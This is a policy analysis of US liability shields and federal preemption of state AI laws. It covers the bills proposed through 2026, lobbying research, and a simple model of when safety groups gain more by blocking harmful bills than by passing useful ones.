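| Section 230 (1996) | Websites are not liable for most of what users post | Almost nothing | Dozens of bills and a presidential veto | An exception for sex trafficking in 2018 |
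| Gun makers' law (2005) | Gun makers and sellers are not liable for most crimes that others commit with guns | A lock or storage device with most handguns that dealers sell | Repeated repeal bills | Congress has not narrowed it |
| Price-Anderson Act (1957) | Total liability for a nuclear accident has a cap | Insurance and industry payments for victims | A constitutional challenge and several expiry dates | In force until 2065, with a much higher cap |
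| Vaccine injury law (1986) | Vaccine makers are immune from many lawsuits | A compensation fund that a vaccine tax pays for | Repeal bills | Still in force |

These laws are between 21 and 69 years old. The sample is biased toward shields that lasted, because few people remember the ones that expired, including many from the pandemic.

Section 230 and the gun makers' law give companies immunity and require little in return. Congress passed Section 230 after a New York court treated an online service as a publisher because it moderated users' posts. Congress hoped websites would remove more harmful material once moderating no longer exposed them to liability, but did not require them to.

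Donald Trump and Joe Biden have both called for the repeal of Section 230. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill partly because it left the section unchanged, and Congress overrode him. It is hard to agree on a replacement because many Republicans want websites to remove less material and many Democrats want them to remove more. Congress did narrow the law in 2018, but only for sex trafficking. It had survivors willing to testify and evidence from Backpage's records, and the Senate passed the change by 97 votes to 2.

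The Price-Anderson Act limits lawsuits but guarantees victims some money. In 1957 private insurers would cover a nuclear plant for only $60 million. Congress required large plants to buy that much insurance, promised another $500 million of public money, and capped liability at the $560 million total. The law had a ten-year term, and each renewal gave Congress a chance to revise it. In 1975 Congress began replacing the public money with payments that every reactor owner must make after a serious accident at any plant. Owners would now pay up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $16 billion in all. Adjusted for inflation, that is more than twice the original cap. In March 2024 Congress used a spending law to extend the act by 40 years, giving up these regular reviews.

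The vaccine law has no expiry date. People with listed injuries can receive money without proving that the maker was careless, and the program has paid more than $5 billion. But in 1986 Congress capped payments for pain and suffering, and for a death, at $250,000 each. It hasn't changed either cap since, and inflation has removed about two-thirds of their value.

Victims are better off under a liability shield that compensates them than under one that only grants immunity, but compensation may also make the shield last longer, because people who have received money have less reason to campaign for repeal. The rising cap on nuclear liability suggests that an expiry date helps offset this.

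### How courts narrow a shield

Courts can narrow a shield without Congress by deciding that some claims fall outside it. They read Section 230 very broadly at first, but more recently some have distinguished what users post from what the company itself does. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit by the parents of two young men who died in a high-speed crash. The parents said a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously.

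In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court let a mother sue after her ten-year-old daughter died copying a "blackout challenge" video. The judges reasoned that TikTok's algorithm had recommended the video to the girl and that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression. But in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a third appeals court rejected a similar claim over racist material that Facebook's algorithm had promoted. The Supreme Court has not settled this disagreement, so the law's protection depends partly on where the injured person sues.

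State courts have also let some suits proceed despite the gun makers' law. The law makes an exception for suits against companies that knowingly break rules on selling or marketing guns. In 2019 Connecticut's highest court used this exception to let families of Sandy Hook school shooting victims sue over a rifle's advertising, and the maker's insurers later agreed to pay $73 million. But in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit under the same exception against American gun companies.

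Section 230 probably does not shield AI companies from liability for what their chatbots write, because the companies' own models produce the text. The law's sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have both taken that view. AI developers that want reliable protection therefore need a new law, which their opponents can still block.

### AI shields proposed since 2025

Four bills show the main designs that legislators have tried.

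| Bill | Main sponsor | Protection | Condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (federal, 2025) | Senator Cynthia Lummis, Republican | Immunity for errors when licensed professionals use the product | Publish technical documents | In committee |
| SB 813 (California, 2025 version) | Senator Jerry McNerney, Democrat | Immunity, later changed to a presumption of due care | Private certification | Became law in 2026 after sponsors had dropped the shield |
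| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | Senator Bill Cunningham, Democrat | Immunity for very large disasters | Publish a safety plan and a report | Stalled |
| HB 628 (Ohio) | Representative Ty Mathews, Republican | Presumption against liability | Verification by a licensed organization | In committee |

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. Under the bill, if a doctor relied on an AI system that recommended the wrong dose, the patient could still sue the doctor but could sue the developer only in limited circumstances, such as recklessness or fraud. The bill would override state-law claims and has no expiry date.

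To qualify, a developer would have to publish a description of the model's training data, tests and limitations. It would also have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including the guidance it gives the people who rate the model's answers during training. It could withhold trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety. After discovering a serious new type of failure, the developer would have 30 days to update these documents. It would lose its immunity for harm that a missed update caused.

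The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and Lummis did not run for re-election.

California's SB 813 originally contained a stronger shield. If a private organization had certified an AI product, its developers and users could defeat a claim for injury or property damage unless they had acted intentionally. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gives the example of a company that notices serious problems with a certified self-driving system and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifying organizations.

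McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the immunity with a presumption that certified developers had taken due care, which contrary evidence could overcome. This version would probably have changed little, because injured people already have to present evidence of carelessness in an ordinary negligence case. The bill stalled that year, and Fathom's co-founder told Axios (*Bill spotlight*, 2025) that a new version would offer a different type of legal protection.

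By July 2026, SB 813 no longer included the liability shield. The provisions that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) dealt with auditing standards and a commission to write them. Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 9, along with a companion law that creates a registry of AI auditors. OpenAI supported both, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

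Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers against claims over disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The disaster had to involve either a weapon, such as a biological one, or an AI system acting largely on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A careless developer could have been immune from these claims but still been sued over a smaller disaster.

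The shield would have covered developers who published a safety plan, followed it before release and published a report on their tests, unless they caused a disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law usually holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

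Illinois's SB 3444 missed a committee deadline in May 2026 and went back to the Senate's assignments committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The state instead passed SB 315, whose annual audits begin in 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Legal Examiner, SB 315 gives injured people no new way to sue.

Fathom has kept promoting its model in other states. The Ohio bill has been in committee since February 2026, according to BillTrack50. Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot program that would give verified companies "evidentiary support" in lawsuits, according to Fathom. The program includes an outside evaluation before the state decides whether to make it permanent.

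Some members of Congress want to make it easier to sue AI developers. Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released in October 2026, would help third parties do so (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

### When preemption works as a shield

A law can protect developers from lawsuits without explicitly granting immunity. Most American negligence and product liability law is state law, so a federal preemption clause may block lawsuits as well as state regulations. In 1976, Congress barred states from adding their own requirements to federal ones for medical devices. In 1996, a catheter burst inside Charles Riegel, and he sued its maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court rejected the suit because federal regulators had approved the device and a damages award would impose an additional state requirement. Members of Congress introduced bills to reverse the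 ruling, but none passed.

The following year, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed a lawsuit over an approved drug. Congress had not passed a similar preemption clause for prescription drugs.

The failed 2025 moratorium would have barred states from placing "legal impediments" on AI, including liability, PYMNTS reported. Its exception for general laws that treat AI like comparable technology might have preserved many ordinary negligence claims.

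The main federal drafts of 2026 do not appear to create a general liability shield. Negligence law applies to everyone, so it probably would not count as "specifically regulating" model development under the June draft, though a state statute imposing special liability for training dangerous models probably would. The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower and covers transparency duties. A developer might argue that it also covers a claim that the company failed to warn the public about a catastrophic risk, but it would be harder to argue that it covers a claim about an unsafe product.

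The Senate negotiators' draft could either help victims or shield developers from liability. Stan reported that the draft's duty of care would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. If victims could sue when a company broke that duty, they might be better off than under state law. If only the government could enforce it, and the preemption clause also blocked state lawsuits, developers would be shielded from claims over the most serious harms.

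Congress could reduce the uncertainty by stating that a bill does not affect state-law claims for damages, though courts could still reject some claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over a missing airbag despite such a provision, because the claim conflicted with a federal plan to introduce airbags gradually.

### The case for a shield

In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, Senator Lummis's office argues that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their products responsibly, and that differing state liability rules discourage investment. A shield could help small developers most, because even a successful legal defense is expensive. Early dismissals under Section 230 have spared many small websites that cost.

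This argument applies to the RISE Act, which would cover developers of any size, but not to SB 3444, which covered only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more than $100 million of computing.

In exchange for the shield, Lummis's bill would give doctors and lawyers more information about the tools they use and let outsiders examine instructions that many companies keep private. But legislators can require disclosure without giving up lawsuits, and California and Illinois have already passed disclosure laws for frontier developers. A shield also gives a company less reason to fix the problems it discloses. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in response to SB 813 that a company that meets good safety standards can already cite them in court as evidence that it took reasonable care.

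Insurance provides a better argument. By the mid-1980s, lawsuits had driven out two of the three American makers of a combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. The remaining company estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales. Congress had good reason to fear that the public would lose a vaccine it needed.

AI insurance is also under some strain. In 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies. But the leading developers have kept raising money and releasing models without a broad liability shield, so there is little sign that they need one to continue. For AI disasters too large for any insurer to cover, Congress could follow the nuclear precedent and require companies to share the cost, under a law with an expiry date so that Congress has to review the liability cap. Reactor owners would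 together contribute up to about $15 billion after an accident. If five AI developers split the same amount equally, each would owe about $3 billion.

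## What it takes to block a bill and how long a block lasts

AI companies that want a broad liability shield or a federal ceiling need Congress to pass a law, while their opponents only need to block it. Research on lobbying suggests that blocking a bill is easier than passing one, but opponents usually have to do it more than once.

### How often the existing policy survives

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and three other political scientists followed 98 federal issues for about four years to see who got what they wanted. Most proposals in Washington get nowhere, so they wanted a sample that wasn't dominated by famous fights. They drew organizations from lobbying disclosure reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the most recent issue they had dealt with. They conducted more than 300 interviews between 1999 and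 2002.

After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it was still the same on 58. It had changed modestly on 13 and significantly on 27, so change was unlikely but usually large. If every later Congress changed policy on the same share of the remaining issues as the second one did, policy would still be the same on about 36 after ten years.

These figures overstate what lobbying against a proposal achieves, because many proposals fail for lack of attention. AI preemption gets plenty of attention, and on the 34 issues in the sample that attracted the most, the existing policy survived four years in 15 cases (44%), compared with 67% for the rest. The sample is small enough that this gap could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to rely on the overall average.

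Baumgartner and colleagues also estimated how a side's chance of success after two years depended on the administration's position and on the side's resources, such as money, lobbyists and members. In the table, "few" and "many" resources mean the 20th and 80th percentiles of resources relative to the side's opponents.

| Situation | Chance of success after two years |
|---|---|
| Defending existing policy, administration wants change | 29% |
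| Defending existing policy, administration does not push for change | 88% |
| Defending existing policy with few resources | 76% |
| Defending existing policy with many resources | 94% |
| Seeking change, administration defends existing policy | 6% |
| Seeking change, administration does not defend existing policy | 24% |
| Seeking change with few resources | 17% |
| Seeking change with many resources | 32% |

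White House opposition hurts defenders of an existing policy far more than a shortage of money does. Part of this difference may arise because presidents can choose fights they expect to win. The comparison also includes only 12 issues on which the administration actively opposed the existing policy.

Money mattered less than many people assume, partly because well-funded groups attract well-funded opponents. One side had much more money on only 19 issues. That side succeeded in five of the 12 cases where it tried to change policy and six of the seven where it defended existing policy.

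Lobbying on AI may be more lopsided. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that Public Citizen counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, more than a quarter of all those registered, and that most represented corporate interests. But companies do not all want the same thing. In the 98-issue study, defenders of the existing policy almost always formed a single side, while the people seeking change split into rival camps on 22 issues.

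It is less clear whether lobbying against a proposal is more effective than lobbying for it. The political scientist Amy McKay argued in a 2012 article that it is. *Presidential Position-Taking, Presidential Success, and Interest Group Activity* (McKay and Webb, 2018) examined 77 proposals on agriculture, energy, health and labor, using interviews that other researchers had conducted with 776 lobbyists in 1983 and 1984. It counted the lobbyists on each side and found that, after accounting for the president's position, lobbying had no significant effect on whether a proposal was adopted. But with only 77 proposals, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and counting lobbyists ignores differences in their connections and experience.

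In *Informational Lobbying*, a review of lobbying research, Lerner (2020) was 70% confident that a dollar spent against a proposal goes further than a dollar spent for it, but warned that the evidence is considerably worse than in other areas of social science. A study of the 2009 climate bill, which passed the House but never got a vote in the Senate, supports the claim. Lobbying by companies that expected the bill to cost them money was significantly more effective than lobbying by companies that expected to gain from it, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*.

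### The ban in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban covered any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted criminal penalties, laws that made AI easier to adopt, and general laws that applied to AI along with other technologies.

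In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) argued that the ban's definitions were broad enough to cover social media algorithms and some privacy rights. Haykel expected the ban to void an Illinois law against discriminatory AI in hiring and a Utah law that makes businesses disclose their use of AI. It might also have voided parts of a Texas privacy law. Republicans had sponsored the Utah and Texas laws, which helps explain why members of both parties opposed the ban.

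Republicans were using budget reconciliation, so 41 senators could not block the bill with a filibuster. Opponents first hoped that the Senate parliamentarian would reject the ban under the Byrd rule. Senator Ted Cruz had tied the ban to $500 million of new broadband money to prevent a rejection, and the parliamentarian accepted his version on June 21. Even Republican senators had predicted that it would be rejected, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

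Five days later the parliamentarian reopened the question, and Cruz's side narrowed the text so that only states that took some of the new money would risk losing their share of an older $42.5 billion broadband program. That still put heavy pressure on poor and rural states. Montana's share of the program equaled 22% of its state budget, compared with 0.3% for New York.

Opponents' remaining option was an amendment to remove the ban, which needed only a simple majority. The amendment needed four Republican votes if all 47 Democrats supported it. Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had reportedly signed a letter asking for the ban's removal, and at least two others had voiced concerns.

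Cruz tried to win Blackburn back by shortening the ban to five years and exempting laws on child safety and on people's rights to their own name, voice and likeness. But a law would lose its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the amendment would probably fail to protect the laws its drafters had in mind. Alvarez recounts that Blackburn turned against the deal, saying that Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

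The lopsided vote exaggerates the opposition to the ban. A few Republicans had decided the outcome, and once the ban was certain to lose, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it. Cruz himself voted to remove it. Alvarez, who opposed the ban, attributes its defeat to poor drafting and the awkward changes needed to fit it into reconciliation, and doubts that nearly every senator objected to the idea.

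Outside the Senate, dozens of Republican governors and attorneys general also opposed the ban, as did the House Freedom Caucus, more than 140 civil-society groups and the advocacy arm of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "far too blunt an instrument". Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she would vote against the whole budget bill if it came back to the House with the ban. The House had passed its version by one vote, so her threat was credible.

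Opponents made no policy concessions to win. They mainly had to commit time and attention at short notice. Jason Van Beek, who lobbied against the ban for the Future of Life Institute, told Obsolete that he had not expected to be fighting this battle so early.

The ban's supporters may have lost more. A political consultant who advised its opponents told Obsolete that the campaign had made it awkward for national Democrats to speak out against individual state laws. Nancy Pelosi's opposition probably helped kill California's SB 1047 in 2024. But when New York's legislature passed its own frontier safety bill in June 2025, neither of the state's senators publicly opposed it, and Governor Hochul signed a revised version that December.

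### The defense bill

House Republican leaders revived the idea less than five months after the Senate vote, this time as an addition to the annual defense bill. President Trump endorsed it on November 18, 2025. Two weeks later Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill was not the "best place" for it.

The proposal never came to a vote, so there is no count of its supporters and no final text to compare with the earlier ban. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* describes it as another attempt to override state laws without a meaningful federal standard. Child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders opposed it.

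Opponents could filibuster this time, so the bill's managers needed 60 votes in the Senate. They also needed the defense bill itself to pass. Attaching a provision to such a bill works well when few people notice it, as with many renewals of expiring laws. When a provision is controversial, party leaders have a reason to drop it before it endangers the rest of the bill. Opponents therefore only had to make preemption controversial enough that leaders would drop it.

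Defenders of an existing policy have only a 29% chance of keeping it for two years when the administration wants it changed, according to an estimate in the 98-issue study. Opponents of preemption have kept the existing policy for nearly two years. One likely reason is that the president's party was divided, with Republican governors defending their own states' laws. The estimate does not account for such divisions.

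Transformer emphasizes how the defeat hurt the industry, through months of lost time and a public endorsement that made Trump look unable to control his party. Transformer and Obsolete are both critical of the industry's campaign, so their judgment that it overreached deserves some caution. But the companies did offer much more in 2026, as Transformer had predicted.

The opponents' victory also had a downside, because nine days after Scalise conceded, Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws to seek part of what Congress had refused.

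Baumgartner and colleagues describe a similar sequence involving AIDS drugs. Activists wanted a trade bill to let manufacturers make cheap generic versions for Africa without paying a license fee. The drug industry had more resources, and Congress dropped the provision. President Clinton then introduced it by executive order, which shows that a group can win in Congress and still lose to a president.

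### How soon a defeated proposal returns

By June 2026 preemption was back in Congress, six months after its second defeat. The table follows it through five versions.

| Version | Length of preemption | Federal rules offered in exchange | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | 10 years | None | Passed the House, then changed in the Senate |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | 5 years | None | Collapsed before the 99–1 vote |
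| Defense bill, November 2025 | No final text | Little or nothing | Leaders dropped it |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | 3 years | Audits, transparency and incident reports | Sponsors reworked it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No end date in the official summary | Similar duties, with narrower preemption | Trahan is revising it |

Sponsors offered more concessions each time Congress turned them down, although the latest version may be permanent. This fits Freitas-Groff's observation that bills defeated in Congress often pass later in a weaker form.

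Local referendums on land preservation provide better data on how often the losing side tries again. Gill and colleagues studied 1,640 of them, held between 1988 and 2012, in which towns and cities voted on spending money to protect open land. In the five years after a vote, places that had narrowly rejected a measure held on average 0.47 more referendums than places that had narrowly approved one. Most of that difference, 0.3 referendums, came in the first year.

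About half of the second attempts passed. Where the first measure failed by less than ten percentage points, the margin improved by about 11 points at the next vote. Some of this improvement was probably chance, since a place where support is unusually low in one vote will tend to be closer to its normal level in the next. Voters may also have become more familiar with the idea.

Supporters of land preservation often won just by trying again, usually without having to offer much. Across the whole sample, places that had lost the first vote asked for less money the next time, but there was no clear sign of this among those that had lost narrowly. The first defeat still had a lasting effect, because the places that lost it never caught up on total funding.

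These were small, often popular local measures, and the data do not show whether a second vote concerned the same land. There are also many more ways to stop a bill in Congress than a measure on a town ballot. But people who want a bill badly enough to bring it within a few votes of passing will probably try again soon. In the 98-issue study, advocates were still working on 87 of the issues after the first two years.

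### When a block wins concessions

Opponents of a bill often have to decide whether to accept an improved version. A better bill can leave them worse off if the changes also make it more likely to pass.

Suppose a safety group rates existing law at 0 and a preemption bill at −10, and the bill has a 20% chance of passing. The expected loss is 2. The sponsors then agree to changes that improve the bill to −4 but also win enough votes to raise its chance of passing to 60%. The expected loss rises to 2.4, so the group would have done better to reject the changes. If the bill had a 60% chance both with and without the changes, they would cut the expected loss from 6 to 2.4.

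If the changes move the bill above 0, the group should want it to pass, so improving the bill no longer conflicts with stopping it. A block that leads to such a bill is a success.

The June 2025 compromise would have cut the ban from ten years to five, but it could have backfired because its exemptions were doubtful and it was meant to win a vote that might have carried the ban through the Senate. The 2026 proposals are harder to judge because advocates disagree about whether they are better than existing law. Bullock considered the June draft worse but thought narrower preemption could make a similar bill worth passing.

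Concessions also divide a bill's opponents. In 2025, child-safety groups, states'-rights conservatives and AI safety advocates could unite against a ban that offered them nothing. A sponsor can satisfy the child-safety groups by exempting child-safety laws, and attract some AI safety advocates by adding audits. OpenAI had earlier asked for preemption alongside a voluntary federal framework, and the trade group TechNet wanted a moratorium only until national standards were ready. If Congress had started with a proposal closer to these, opponents might have found it harder to block.

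Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, also contributed to the better offers. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that it had moved her to support the June draft. It also led some officials in the Trump administration to take AI risks more seriously. The 2025 defeats helped by keeping preemption available as a bargaining chip until then.

The delay also gave the states time to act. After the Senate vote, California enacted its frontier safety law in September 2025, New York in December and Illinois in 2026. Even if Congress overrides these laws, blocking the first ban will have let some safety rules apply for a while.

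### What blocking leaves in place

The federal government can still regulate AI when a federal AI bill is blocked. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether.

Bullock takes no position on whether the order was justified, since that depends on how serious the vulnerability behind it was. He objects that the government appeared to have been caught by surprise, used powers that weren't designed for AI models, and gave Anthropic no due process. He expects that without legislation, the executive branch and the intelligence agencies will keep handling dangerous models this way, case by case and increasingly as a matter of national security. The White House had also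 set up a program, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' hacking abilities before release, but it was voluntary.

If Bullock is right, a group that keeps blocking federal bills is choosing this arrangement over whatever Congress might have passed. It may suit safety advocates only when officials are worried about AI. It may also do little for companies, which face no federal licensing law but can still lose a product overnight.

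Congress could pass a statute that overrides state AI laws and still leave the executive branch free to act case by case. A law requiring audits and incident reports, for example, would leave export controls available unless Congress also restricted their use, as the FRONTIER Act would.

The other reply is that a bad statute would be worse than none, and Bullock accepts this for the June draft. He expected states to pass stronger laws as the risks became harder to deny. The draft would have displaced those laws, and losing them could do more harm than another year or two of improvised federal decisions.

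Executive decisions are also easier to undo. In 1997 the Clinton administration limited how much land mining companies could use for processing ore and dumping waste. Baumgartner and colleagues describe how the industry asked Congress to overturn the limit but won only an exemption for one mine in Washington State. After George W. Bush took office in 2001, his appointees rescinded the limit without needing Congress. A future administration could drop export controls on AI models just as easily, including any that protect the public.

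## Dividing effort between blocking and passing laws, and choosing the moment

Opponents often have to block a harmful bill again a year after stopping it, and a useful law may be repealed after the next election. A group with limited money therefore needs some estimate of how much harm it prevents by blocking a bill and how much good it does by passing one.

### What a block is worth

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are guesses. Suppose a law does harm worth *H* each year it is in force and still matters. Congress repeals it at a yearly rate *r*. If opponents block it now, Congress passes it later at a yearly rate *b*. The law stops mattering at a yearly rate *d*, for instance because the kind of AI it covers has gone out of use.

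If the bill passes today, the chance that the law is in force is 100%, and if opponents block it, the chance is zero. Repeal narrows this gap from one side and later passage narrows it from the other, so after *t* years the gap has shrunk to *e*<sup>−(*r*+*b*)*t*</sup>. The chance that the law still matters by then is *e*<sup>−*dt*</sup>. Multiplying these two figures by *H* and adding up the result over all future years gives the harm that the block prevents:

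*H* / (*r* + *b* + *d*)

For a fast-changing technology and a determined sponsor, *r* might be 0.02, *d* 0.20 and *b* 0.30. These rates add up to 0.52, so the block prevents 1.9 years of harm. It reduces the average time the law is in force and relevant from 4.8 years to 2.9. If the sponsor is less persistent and *b* is only 0.05, the block prevents 3.7 years of harm.

| Years of harm prevented | Bill likely to pass later (*b* = 0.30) | Bill unlikely to pass later (*b* = 0.05) |
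|---|---|---|
| Law soon stops mattering (*d* = 0.20), repeal is rare (*r* = 0.02) | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Law soon stops mattering, repeal is easier (*r* = 0.10) | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Law matters for decades (*d* = 0.02), repeal is rare | 2.9 | 11.1 |
| Law matters for decades, repeal is easier | 2.4 | 5.9 |

When the technology changes quickly, making a law harder to repeal may add little to the value of blocking it. In the first example, making repeal impossible would raise that value only from 1.9 years to 2.0.

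The guess about *d* matters far more. The 50-year half-life in Freitas-Groff's referendum study implies that *r* and *b* sum to about 0.014. A block would then prevent 4.7 years of harm if *d* were 0.20, but 72 years if the law never stopped mattering (*d* = 0). Anyone who says blocking an AI bill is worth decades of effort is therefore assuming the bill will still matter decades from now.

Harm can also grow as more people use AI. If it grows at a yearly rate *g*, the formula becomes *H* / (*r* + *b* + *d* − *g*). With *b* at 0.05 and *g* at about 0.10, blocking the bill prevents the equivalent of 5.9 years of harm at today's level. If *g* is greater than *r* + *b* + *d*, the total has no limit, so the calculation makes sense only up to a chosen year.

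The formula also assumes that the bill comes back unchanged, but preemption came back with more concessions after each defeat. Suppose the version that eventually passes does 60% less harm. In the example with a determined sponsor, that avoids another 1.7 years' worth of harm, which nearly doubles the value of the block.

### Comparing a shield with a transparency law

The same formula gives the value of passing a good law, with *H* as the yearly benefit and *b* as the rate at which legislators would pass the law later if it failed now. The formula doesn't inherently favor blocking bad laws over passing good ones, so the choice depends on the values entered and on how much a given amount of effort changes each bill's chance of passing.

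A safety group with $1 million to spend could either fight a liability shield that companies badly want or campaign for a transparency law that few other groups are working on.

| | Blocking the shield | Passing the transparency law |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm or benefit | 10 | 4 |
| Repeal rate, *r* | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Rate of later passage, *b* | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Rate of becoming irrelevant, *d* | 0.20 | 0.20 |
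| Total value of winning | 19.2 | 11.4 |
| Change in the odds from $1 million | 4 percentage points | 6 percentage points |
| Expected value of spending it | 0.77 | 0.69 |

The two options are worth almost the same, although the shield does two and a half times as much harm each year as the transparency law does good. If the shield's sponsors would mostly give up after a defeat, with *b* at 0.05, blocking it would be worth 1.48, more than twice as much as passing the transparency law. But if other groups were already likely to stop the shield, and the money raised the chance of blocking it by only one percentage point, blocking would be worth 0.19.

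The change in the odds is the hardest number to estimate. Defenders of existing policy win more often than people seeking change, but that is little evidence of how much an extra dollar would improve either side's chances. In the 98-issue lobbying study, going from few resources to many raised the defenders' chance of success by 18 percentage points and the challengers' by 15. That difference is small, so the study only weakly supports the idea that money helps defenders more.

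Writing a bill can sometimes help a group block someone else's, particularly when legislators feel they have to support something. In October 2026, Democrats feared that Republicans would use the weeks after the election to pass their own AI bill. Hashim and Irwin reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026) that Democrats concluded they needed alternatives to keep momentum from building behind it.

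### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much preserving it is worth. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. They showed that a positive expected benefit isn't enough to justify an irreversible choice, because making it gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. A company that can build a factory now or next year may do better to wait, even if the factory looks profitable today.

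Suppose Congress is considering a permanent licensing rule for frontier models. The rule is equally likely to do good worth 6 a year or harm worth 5 a year, in either case for ten years. Enacting it now has an expected value of 5, which is half of 60 minus half of 50. If Congress instead waits a year, learns whether the rule is good and enacts it only if it is, the expected value is half of 54, or 27. If Congress could repeal a bad rule after one year, enacting it now would be worth half of 60 minus half of 5, or 27.5, and Congress would have no reason to wait.

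Going without a rule can also have irreversible effects. Suppose a disaster causing a loss of 1,000 might happen during the year of waiting, and the rule would have prevented it. Waiting was ahead by 22 before counting this risk, so it becomes the worse choice if the chance of disaster is above 2.2%. If the rule would stop only half of such disasters, the chance has to exceed 4.4%. Charles Kolstad examined a similar conflict in climate policy in 1996, where both greenhouse gas emissions and spending on pollution controls are hard to reverse.

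Waiting is also useful only if Congress learns something and can act on it. A federal ceiling limits what Congress can learn because it stops states from trying stricter rules, while transparency and incident-reporting laws produce information that legislators can use later. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger when a bill would create a permanent ceiling or liability shield than when it would create a reporting duty.

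### Policy windows

Legislators can rarely choose freely when to act. The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on federal health and transportation policy in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that a major change becomes possible when people in government recognize a problem, specialists already have a workable proposal, and the political mood is favorable. He called these opportunities policy windows. Some are predictable, such as the renewal of an expiring program, while others follow a disaster or an election. They usually close quickly, so advocates who start drafting after a window opens are often too late.

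One such window opened in 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that OpenAI publicly supported licensing powerful models and governments held a summit on AI safety. Congress passed no frontier AI law, and federal officials later began opposing state ones. Anthropic's Mythos announcement in April 2026 brought the subject back, but that opportunity faded as well. In mid-September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the window to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", though a few senators were still trying.

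The election created another opportunity. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks a crisis could now build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story. Several sponsors have bill text ready in case that happens. But a crisis can help a bad bill as much as a good one, because legislators in a hurry read less carefully. So safety advocates should also decide in advance which clauses they would oppose even in an emergency bill.

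### The calendar from 2027 to 2029

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Donald Trump remains president until January 2029, so government will be divided for the rest of his term (NPR, *Democrats win the Senate, setting up divided government*, 2026). Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the morning after the election, that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto.

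| Period | What blocks a bill | What to prepare for |
|---|---|---|
| Until early January 2027 | A Senate filibuster | Preemption in a defense or spending bill |
| January 2027 to January 2029 | Democratic leaders, a filibuster or Trump's veto | A compromise the president might sign |
| From about the summer of 2028 | The same | New agency rules that the next Congress could cancel |
| From January 2029 | Depends on the 2028 elections | Attempts at repeal, or a second chance for failed bills |

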